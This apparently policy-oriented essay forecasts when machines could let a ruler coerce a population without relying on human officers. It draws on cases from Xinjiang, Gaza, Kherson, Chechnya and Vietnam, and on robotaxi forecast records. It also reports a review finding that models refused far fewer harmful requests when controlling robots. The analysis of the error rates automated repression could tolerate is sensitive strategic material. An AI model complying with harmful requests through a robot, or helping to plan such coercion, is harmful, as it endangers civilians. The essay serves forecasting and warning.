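The authorities may not have regarded most of these detentions as mistakes. ICIJ, the network of journalists that led the reporting on the leak, cites the researcher Adrian Zenz in *About the China Cables Investigation*. He says official websites often describe the camps as places to "wash brains, cleanse hearts". If the aim is to change a whole population, detaining almost anyone would serve it. ICIJ also reports that the Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

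American police have also arrested people whom facial recognition software misidentified, as Tokson notes. But those people could go to court and talk to reporters. In Xinjiang, the victims suffered nearly all the harm from a mistake, so the police could use a crude system long before it was accurate. They still needed people to check the names, make the arrests and guard the camps.

### Lavender and the drones over Kherson

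The Israeli army has reportedly accepted high error rates even when choosing whom to kill. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. Even if the software had identified the militant correctly, around 95% of the dead in such a strike would be civilians.

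The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the public evidence. If the officers' account is right, the army required far less accuracy than a taxi company does.

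The drone pilots who attacked Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the front line, did not need to know who anyone was. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone units had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city since the previous July. It found that the attacks were deliberate, were meant to spread terror, and amounted to crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians. The pilots watched their victims on live video, so poor identification can't explain the attacks.

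The attacks on Kherson kept people indoors and drove many out, which supports the view that fear can work without any precision about who deserves punishment. But they did not make the city obey Russia, and Ukraine still governs it. A ruler using such attacks at home could not keep his own streets empty for long.

### When obedience stops paying

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gave the best-known argument for a higher standard of reliability in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). People obey a violent government because obeying is safer than disobeying. If the government attacks the obedient as often as the disobedient, obeying makes no one safer. People may even be safer with the rebels, who can offer some protection.

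By this argument, the share of innocent people among the victims matters less than it seems, because someone deciding whether to organise a protest considers how much the decision changes their own risk. In the imaginary city, an organiser has a 90% chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1% chance. Staying out of politics therefore cuts the risk by 89 percentage points, even though 92% of the people on the list are innocent. If the software flagged 10% of people regardless of what they did, staying out of politics would not cut the risk.

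A ruler can therefore frighten people into obedience with software that is usually wrong about the people it flags, provided that it flags most organisers and only a small share of everyone else. He can't do it with software that flags people for things they can't change. *The Karakax List* analyses a leaked document about 311 people from one county in Xinjiang. All of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned, and officials had interned all of them at some point. The document does not show how many other people with relatives abroad avoided the camps. If people can be punished because a cousin goes abroad, they can't make themselves safer by obeying, although the cousin may be more afraid to go.

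### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

The evidence on whether indiscriminate violence backfires is mixed. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) cites a review by Kalyvas that lists 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which such violence provoked more violence from insurgents. Lyall argued that such studies often lack a fair comparison. They record the people who joined the rebels after an attack but not those it scared off, and they don't show what would have happened without the attack.

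Lyall studied Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled villages between 2000 and 2005. Most of the shelling followed a doctrine of firing at random times to restrict the insurgents' movements. Most of the rest came from a base where soldiers fired shells while drunk. Lyall matched each of 159 strikes with a village that the Russians had not shelled at the time and that was similar in size, poverty, altitude and earlier violence. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

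The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall therefore attributed a reduction of about 24% to the shelling, which had killed at least 265 people. He found no sign that the insurgents had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages.

This is good evidence that indiscriminate violence does not always backfire within three months. It is weaker evidence that such violence makes a population obedient, because a village that hated the Russians but was too frightened to attack them would count as a success. Russia also had nearly 80,000 soldiers in a region about the size of New Jersey.

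Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found the opposite in Vietnam, where an algorithm accidentally created a natural experiment. A computer combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5, then rounded it to a whole number. The US Air Force used the rounded score as one factor in planning its raids. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was therefore rated less secure and was more likely to be bombed than one that scored 2.51, although the two were practically the same.

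By comparing hamlets on either side of these cut-offs, Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when bombing rose from nothing to the average level:

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Communist guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Communist political organisation active | +25 |
| Communist attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |

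The effect on guerrilla squads is large, since only 38% of the sample had one. The hamlets near the cut-offs had been similar before they got their scores. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them, and being below a cut-off had no effect.

The bombing also made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next scores and made further raids more likely. A government that let software choose its targets could get into the same loop, in which wrong attacks create enemies and the software counts those enemies as evidence that the attacks were justified.

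Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, offers a way to reconcile such results. He argues that government violence inflames a rebellion unless it is heavy enough that the rebels can't replace their losses. A government with poor information can compensate by using more violence. If three out of every four rebel bullets hit the government's supporters but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government has to fire three times as many bullets to inflict equal losses. On this theory, a ruler could use inaccurate machines if he had enough of them and was willing to kill on a huge scale.

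Zhukov tested the theory on monthly records from Chechnya's districts between 2000 and 2012. One of his models predicted fewer than one rebel attack after a month with no government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one after 250. The same rise and fall appeared in 60% to 96% of the conflicts he studied in 71 other countries, depending on the dataset and the model.

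The evidence is thin at the extreme levels that matter most to his argument. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and few came near 250. His other model predicted 297 rebel attacks a month just before the rebellion collapsed, but no district had more than 64. The theory also does not fit Vietnam well, because the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant on South Vietnam without breaking the insurgency.

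His finding about information is more relevant to machines. In countries with many secret police agencies, rebel violence began to fall at a much lower level of government violence. Governments don't create secret police at random, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that a ruler with better surveillance needs to kill fewer people, so he would gain from more accurate machines even if he didn't care about the victims.

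### Facial recognition and protest in China

These three studies are about armed rebels, who differ from people deciding whether to join a march. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied how facial recognition affected unrest in China, using 9,267 events that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more of the software after unrest, so a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would not have shown its effect.

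Unrest elsewhere in China is more likely to spread to places where the weather is favourable, for example where there is no thunderstorm. Beraja and colleagues tested whether favourable weather increased unrest less where the police had already bought more facial recognition software. An increase of one standard deviation in the software reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of software and cameras reduced it by more than half.

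Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern local governments. But the estimate for police software alone is imprecise and is not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of its four versions. The police also chose where to buy the software, although they could not control the weather. Only a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats.

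The study suggests that the systems of the 2010s, though less accurate than today's, were already good enough to discourage some unrest, but it did not measure how often the software misidentified people. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is the clearest sign so far of machines reducing a government's need for human enforcers.

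### Mistakes that could cost a ruler his power

Most of a ruler's mistakes may do him little harm while a few are ruinous. Suppose that wrongly killing a stranger harms him a tenth as much as a correct killing benefits him. He then gains on average from any killing that has more than a 9% chance of being correct. Now suppose that one in every 100 wrong victims is the child of a general whose loyalty he needs, and that this mistake does him 100 times as much harm as a correct killing does good. The average harm from a mistake rises to about 1.1 times the benefit of a correct killing, and the threshold rises to 52%. Machines that can't recognise his supporters are therefore much more dangerous to him in the capital, where those supporters live, than in a distant province.

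A victim with no connection to the elite can also set off a revolt. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country and lasted for months. The government survived, but its forces killed hundreds of people while suppressing the protests. A ruler who relied on machines could not count on human forces to do this if the machines failed.

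Machines that fail to do their job are a separate danger to a ruler. Suppose he has to hold 20 sites on the night of an uprising, and his machines have a 95% chance of holding each one. If failures at different sites are unrelated, he has a 36% chance of holding all 20 and a 98% chance of losing no more than three, which he could probably retake with reserves. If the machines all fail together because they share a fault that the crowd can trigger, he has a 95% chance of holding every site and a 5% chance of losing them all.

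A taxi company could tolerate a 5% risk of total failure because it can try again the next day. A ruler whose system fails during an uprising may be overthrown before he can try again, and uprisings are too rare for him to measure the risk beforehand.

### How high the bar is for each task

| Task | Cost to the ruler of acting against the wrong person | Cost to the ruler of failing to do the job |
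|---|---|---|
| Watching | Low, especially if officers check the flags | Low for most people the system misses |
| Guarding a fixed point | Low under curfew, higher if officials and deliveries have to pass | High, because one gap can let in a crowd |
| Pursuing | Low | Usually low, since cameras may find the person again |
| Arresting | Often low, because police can release people | Low for one suspect, high for the leaders of a coup |
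| Dispersing a crowd | Low with tear gas, high with bullets | Possibly his power |
| Killing | Low in a war zone, high in his own capital | Usually low if he can send another drone |

Automated surveillance clearly needs less reliability than a driverless taxi service, and so does automated killing where the ruler doesn't need the survivors' cooperation. Governments have already used automated surveillance at scale. The history of driverless taxis therefore probably overstates how long it takes for machines to become capable of either.

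Indifference to mistakes helps much less with arrests, because a government that doesn't care whether it has the right person still needs a machine that can hold someone who resists.

Crowd dispersal is the hardest task to compare with consumer service. The machines hardly need to distinguish one person from another, since everyone in the square is a target, and they can treat people far more roughly than a taxi can. But they have to work when the crowd gathers, against people who are trying to stop them, and a ruler with no human enforcers in reserve would need more confidence in them than Waymo needed to open in a new city.

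## What the cases imply for forecasts of automated coercion

To clear a square without officers, a ruler needs machines that work among hostile people on the night he sends them out. No government has shown that it has such machines. Past cases can help forecast when one might, but the answer depends heavily on which cases the forecaster uses and how they treat forecasts that have not come true.

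### The cases side by side

In this table, the cost of an error means the cost to whoever operates the machine.

| Case | Setting | People nearby | Handling | Cost of an error | Human help | Forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Open | Mostly cooperative | None | Very high | Remote assistance | Best forecasts months to three years late; most company targets unmet |
| Shelf-moving robots | Closed | Trained staff | Standard shelves | Low | Staff on site | No dated forecast; a million robots in 13 years |
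| Picking and stowing robots | Closed | Trained staff | Varied objects | Moderate | Staff on site | Amazon's "at least ten years" has held so far |
| Household robots | Open | Cooperative | Varied objects | High | Often remote driving | South Korea's 2013 target missed |
| Driverless haul trucks | Closed | Trained staff | None | Low, because they can stop | Staff on site | Over four years early |
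| US Army ground robots | Open | Hostile | Little | High | Remote driving | 2015 goal missed |
| Ukrainian ground robots | Open | Hostile | Little | Low | Remote driving | No dated forecast; 15,000 delivered in 2025 |
| American civil drones | Open | Mostly indifferent | None | Low | Pilot | Forecast of 2011 far too low, forecast of 2016 too high |
| Parcel drones | Open | Cooperative | Gentle release | Very high | No pilot for each drone | Nine years instead of four or five |
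| Attack drones | Open | Hostile | None | Very low | Pilot | No dated forecast; output up 900-fold in three years |
| Police patrol robots | Open | Mixed | None | Moderate | Often an escort | Most known American deployments ended |

Robotaxis and parcel drones were late. Both had to work without a person steering them, and their operators could not tolerate a serious accident. Machines that handle varied objects have also made slow progress, even in Amazon's warehouses, where everyone cooperates. Attack drones spread faster than anything else in the table, so hostile people don't always cause delay. But attack drones have human pilots, and armies expect to lose some of the machines.

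Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together. Robotaxis, for example, operate in open settings and their accidents can have severe consequences, so their record doesn't show how much each trait delayed them.

Watching people has none of the traits associated with delay. Killing has few of them if a pilot steers the machine and the ruler does not much care whom it hits. Guarding a gate is similar to work at a mine, except that some people want to get past the machine. Arresting someone requires a machine to handle a struggling person. Dispersing a crowd takes place in an open setting among hostile people, and failure could remove the ruler from power. Forecasts for arrests and crowd dispersal therefore need the largest corrections.

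### Turning a past delay into a ratio

A forecaster can measure a delay by dividing the time an event took by the time the forecast allowed. In April 2016 Christiano gave a 60% chance that ten American cities would have self-driving ride services by July 2023, which allowed 7.25 years. Waymo counted ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, after 9.8 years, for a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio is also about 1.4 using August 2026, when anyone could ride in ten areas. His 2023 forecast allowed 2.5 years for an event that took 2.6 or 3.1 years, depending on which date is used, for a ratio of 1.0 or 1.2.

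These ratios slightly understate his error. Giving 60% by July 2023 implies a somewhat earlier median date, which would raise the first ratio. A stricter definition of the event would raise both. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that Waymo did not cover the whole of any city it served.

Many forecasts have no final ratio because the event has not happened. Their ratios to date should count as lower bounds. Leaving these forecasts out would make it look as if robotaxis had arrived on time, and entering them as zeros would be worse. The ratio grows every day that a forecast remains unmet, but stops growing if the owner abandons the programme.

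| Robotaxi forecast | Ratio | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a Ford with no steering wheel by 2021 | Just under 1.2 when it stopped | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Christiano, 2023: ten cities by January 2026 | 1.2 | Came true |
| Christiano, 2016: ten cities by July 2023 | 1.4 | Came true |
| Lyft, 2016: most rides driverless by 2021 | 1.9 so far | Unmet |
| Tesla, 2015: full autonomy in three years | Over 3.6 so far | Unmet |
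| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Over 4 so far | Unmet |

The average ratio of 1.3 for the two forecasts that came true is clearly too low for the whole group, because it leaves out the forecasts that have not come true. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as someone observed it. Ford drops out first, leaving five forecasts. One of those came true at a ratio of 1.2, so 80% were still unmet. One of the remaining four came true at 1.4, which leaves 80% × ¾ = 60% unmet. The other three have run far longer without coming true, so the estimated unmet share has not fallen to half and the group has no median ratio yet.

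The method assumes that abandoned programmes had the same prospects as those that continued. Ford abandoned its programme partly because it saw no profitable business, so the true share of unmet forecasts is probably higher than 60%. Six hand-picked forecasts also can't give a precise figure.

Both successful forecasts came from Christiano, who was not selling cars. The companies were promoting themselves and mostly forecast harder events. Much of the difference between a ratio of 1.4 and one of 4 therefore comes from who made the forecasts and which events they forecast.

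### One forecast, three reference classes

Suppose that in December 2026 an engineer gives December 2036 as the median date by which a government will have used machines to clear 1,000 resisting people from a street in its capital. No officer may be within a kilometre, and there must be at least twenty machines for each remote operator. The forecast is for ten years ahead, so each ratio converts directly into a new date.

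| Past forecast | Ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis: Christiano, 2023 | 1.2 | Late 2038 |
| Robotaxis: Christiano, 2016 | 1.4 | Late 2040 |
| Robotaxis: Musk, 2019 | Over 4 | After 2066 |
| Ground robots: US Congress, 2000 | Over 1.7 | After late 2043 |
| Drones: FAA, 2011 | Under 0.7 | Before late 2033 |
| Drones: Amazon, 2013 | About 2 | About 2046 |

The ground-robot ratio is a lower bound because the Army still hasn't met the goal. The FAA's ratio is an upper bound because the number of drones had passed the FAA's forecast for 2020 by 2017.

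Using only the drone cases still gives answers about 13 years apart. The FAA was forecasting how many piloted drones people would buy, while Amazon was forecasting a drone that had to fly itself safely over people. Amazon's forecast is more like the engineer's because both depend on a machine operating itself, although a ruler would accept more accidents than Amazon would.

The ratio of actual to predicted time is also misleading for short forecasts. In 2022 the robot makers' trade association expected factories to install 600,000 robots in 2023, but annual installations didn't pass that number until 2025. That took a little over three years instead of a little over one, a ratio of nearly 3. Yet installations in 2024 were only 10% below the forecast level, so this case doesn't justify turning a ten-year forecast into a thirty-year one.

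An engineer with nothing to sell is more like Christiano than like Musk, so Christiano's ratio is the better one to apply to the engineer's forecast, and it gives a date of about 2040. But that ratio comes from self-driving cars, which most people didn't try to obstruct, so it may not account for resistance to automated coercion.

### The case for much longer timelines

Confidence in robotaxis was once very high. *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) recalls that in May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. More than eight years later, Waymo has about 4,000 cars. Lee, a journalist who had expected large-scale commercial service soon, thought the mood in the AI industry in January 2025 was much like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018.

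Clearing a crowd also requires solving several difficult problems at once. Suppose a government needs machines that can move through a crowd, machines that can take hold of people, and a remote staff that can cope with a surge in requests. If each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2036, the chance that all three will be ready is 0.5³ = 12.5%. An engineer who works on one of these problems could easily be too optimistic about the whole system.

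Measured progress in driving has also been slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared how quickly AI was learning to complete longer tasks in different fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The length of task AI could complete was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. At that pace a tenfold improvement takes about 5.5 years, compared with the roughly two years implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla. METR warned that its estimate for any one field was noisy, and Tesla was not the leading robotaxi company.

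Perhaps the best argument for long timelines is that work on automated coercion may hardly have begun. Google started its car project 11 years before Waymo opened a driverless service in Phoenix. There is no public evidence that any government has run a comparable programme for machines that disperse crowds. A programme that started now and moved at Google's pace would open its first service, in one favourable place, in about 2037.

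This argument, though, depends too much on promotional dates and on machines that had to satisfy passengers and insurers. The 12.5% is also too low, because better AI would help with all three problems at once. Slow development doesn't guarantee slow spread either. Waymo took about five years to expand from one metropolitan area to five, but roughly tripled that number during 2026.

### The case for a delay of years and wide uncertainty

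A missed forecast is often weaker evidence than people think. Suppose someone in 2016 found two views equally plausible, Christiano's 60% chance of ten cities by July 2023 and a sceptic's 10%. The failure had a 40% probability on Christiano's view and a 90% probability on the sceptic's. After it, the sceptic's view deserves 69% confidence, up from 50% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69). That is a real change, but it falls far short of showing that robots always take decades.

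Christiano learned to trust some kinds of scepticism more, though not enormously more, and his next forecast was off by at most seven months. Forecasters who use probabilities can evidently learn from this record without adding decades to every date.

On this view, the engineer's date should move from 2036 to around 2040, though anything from the early 2030s to after the middle of the century remains plausible. A legislature could use this forecast to plan, since it would have a good chance of getting more than ten years to prepare but could not count on having even five.

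This view's weakness is that it takes its ratio from a machine that works among cooperative people. If hostile crowds cause as much delay as the Army's record suggests, the median should be later than 2043. But a ruler who distrusted his soldiers would have more reason to keep paying for robots than the Army did, because the Army had soldiers who could do the job.

### The case that advanced AI breaks the pattern

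All these ratios depend on how fast human engineers worked. If AI systems did the research and engineering, past delays might be a poor guide to future ones. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to automate research on both software and hardware could speed up its own progress, so that many powerful abilities appear at around the same time.

In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the argument for software depends on whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling in quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, and they can produce the next doubling. Estimates from past research are inconclusive, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the condition holds.

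Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, extends the argument to machines. He reasons that an AI that could do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. A $30,000 robot that replaced one $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Using American data on what industries buy from each other, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. A state with such an economy would need "ever fewer soldiers" to use its weapons.

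In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research institute Forethought divide this growth into phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in such a boom. But in the first phase, a ruler would still depend on human workers, even if AI gave the instructions.

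Binder's calculation starts from an AI that can do the work humans do. He writes that current systems are not close to this, and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Once it does, he expects the economy's total output to take several years to double, because few robots exist to begin the work. He therefore forecasts a short wait after such an AI arrives, but not when it will arrive.

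Faster research would shorten some parts of the wait more than others. Suppose the corrected wait of 14 years consists of nine years of design and programming and five years of building machines, testing them and training staff. If AI makes the design and programming ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 years. Even if that work took no time at all, the other five years would remain. AI could shorten some of those five years too, for instance by running more factories and simulations in parallel. Testing would be harder to speed up, because a government can't stage thousands of real uprisings.

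Binder says hardware is not the bottleneck, and points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But Ukrainian ground robots still cannot clear a building without soldiers, even with human operators controlling them, which suggests that hardware is part of the obstacle to automated coercion. Jammed links and poor camera views cause some of the trouble, and an AI on board could partly avoid these problems. Fixing the rest would require a better machine, though AI might help to design it.

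### Which AI gains have carried over to robots

AI has become much better at programming robots. In August 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck trying to connect to a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.7, completed four programming tasks in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams had taken 181 minutes with Claude's help. The team members were not robotics experts, however, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Opus 4.7 failed at the final task, which was to make the dog push a beach ball back to its starting point. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this.

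AI agents can train robots too. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes a system built by NVIDIA researchers, in which agents with a laboratory of robot arms worked out how to teach the arms both tasks. This is a small example of AI doing robotics research.

General models can now control simulated robots without robot training. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent documentation and basic tools, and let it write its own control programs. The agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on seven tasks, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. It succeeded in 28.1% of trials on unfamiliar kitchen tasks with several steps.

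Other results show the same contrast between narrow and broad tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by Grid Robotics, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48% on one simulated benchmark, compared with 0.88% for a previous-generation model using the same interface. Astra beat all 40 robot-control models then on the public leaderboard. But the best scores on three broader benchmarks were between 16.8% and 23.2%, and Astra solved none of the 11 locomotion tasks in one of them. Models trained specifically for robots also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the simulated conditions differed from those in its training.

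Speed is a worse problem for crowd control. Many simulators pause the world while the model computes its next action. On one set of difficult routes described in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, removing the pause reduced the share of runs that eight models completed safely from 19.8% to 0.7% and increased collisions 12-fold. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that a general model succeeded in about 83% of 1,000 attempts at tasks such as opening a laptop. A typical attempt took 6.4 minutes, about 80% of which was spent waiting for the model. A person in a crowd could walk away or tip the robot over long before the model selected an action.

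AI has therefore improved the engineering of robots much more than their behaviour in live conditions. This supports the prediction that research will speed up, but is weak evidence that machines will soon handle a hostile crowd. The jump from 0.88% to 22.48% is also a reason not to assume that today's weaknesses will last.

The review also reports that six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot. Davidson and colleagues hope that designers will make military AI follow the law, but training a model to refuse in conversation evidently isn't enough to make it refuse when it controls a robot.

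### Needing fewer enforcers before needing none

The engineer's forecast is about machines that work without officers nearby, but a ruler could become much safer from officers' refusal before such machines exist. Suppose he needs 10,000 officers to hold his capital, and only 2,000 of them would obey any order. Without machines, he has to consider what the other 8,000 will accept. If machines take over 80% of the work, he needs only those 2,000.

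If a leader needs *N* officers without machines and *L* officers would obey any order, machines have to do a share of the work equal to 1 − *L*/*N*. If he needs 10,000 officers and 5,000 would obey any order, machines have to do only half the work. Binder makes a similar argument about industry: if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. A coup may need even fewer people, since Davidson and colleagues note that some have succeeded with a few battalions.

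The past cases vary widely in how much labour machines save. Amazon's stowing robots nearly triple what each worker can put away, while the patrol robot in Times Square needed two officers to escort it. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, so automation has probably begun to reduce the number of officers police need.

The share of working hours that machines take over can be a misleading measure of how much a government still depends on its officers, because officers are more likely to refuse some tasks than others. Machines are likely to take over surveillance first, which few officers refuse to do. The soldiers in Seoul held back when they would have had to injure people up close, and machines are worst at that kind of physical work. A government could automate 80% of its policing hours and still depend on people to carry out nearly all the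 orders they might refuse. Armed drones are an exception, because one willing pilot can carry out an attack that a whole line of soldiers might refuse to make.

The ruler also has to plan for an uprising, when a fleet that normally needs about 800 remote staff could need 12,000.

Forecasts should therefore give dates for several levels of dependence on human officers, such as when a government could hold its capital with half as many officers, then with a fifth as many. A forecaster can without contradiction expect a government to need 80% fewer officers by 2035 and to need some until after 2050.
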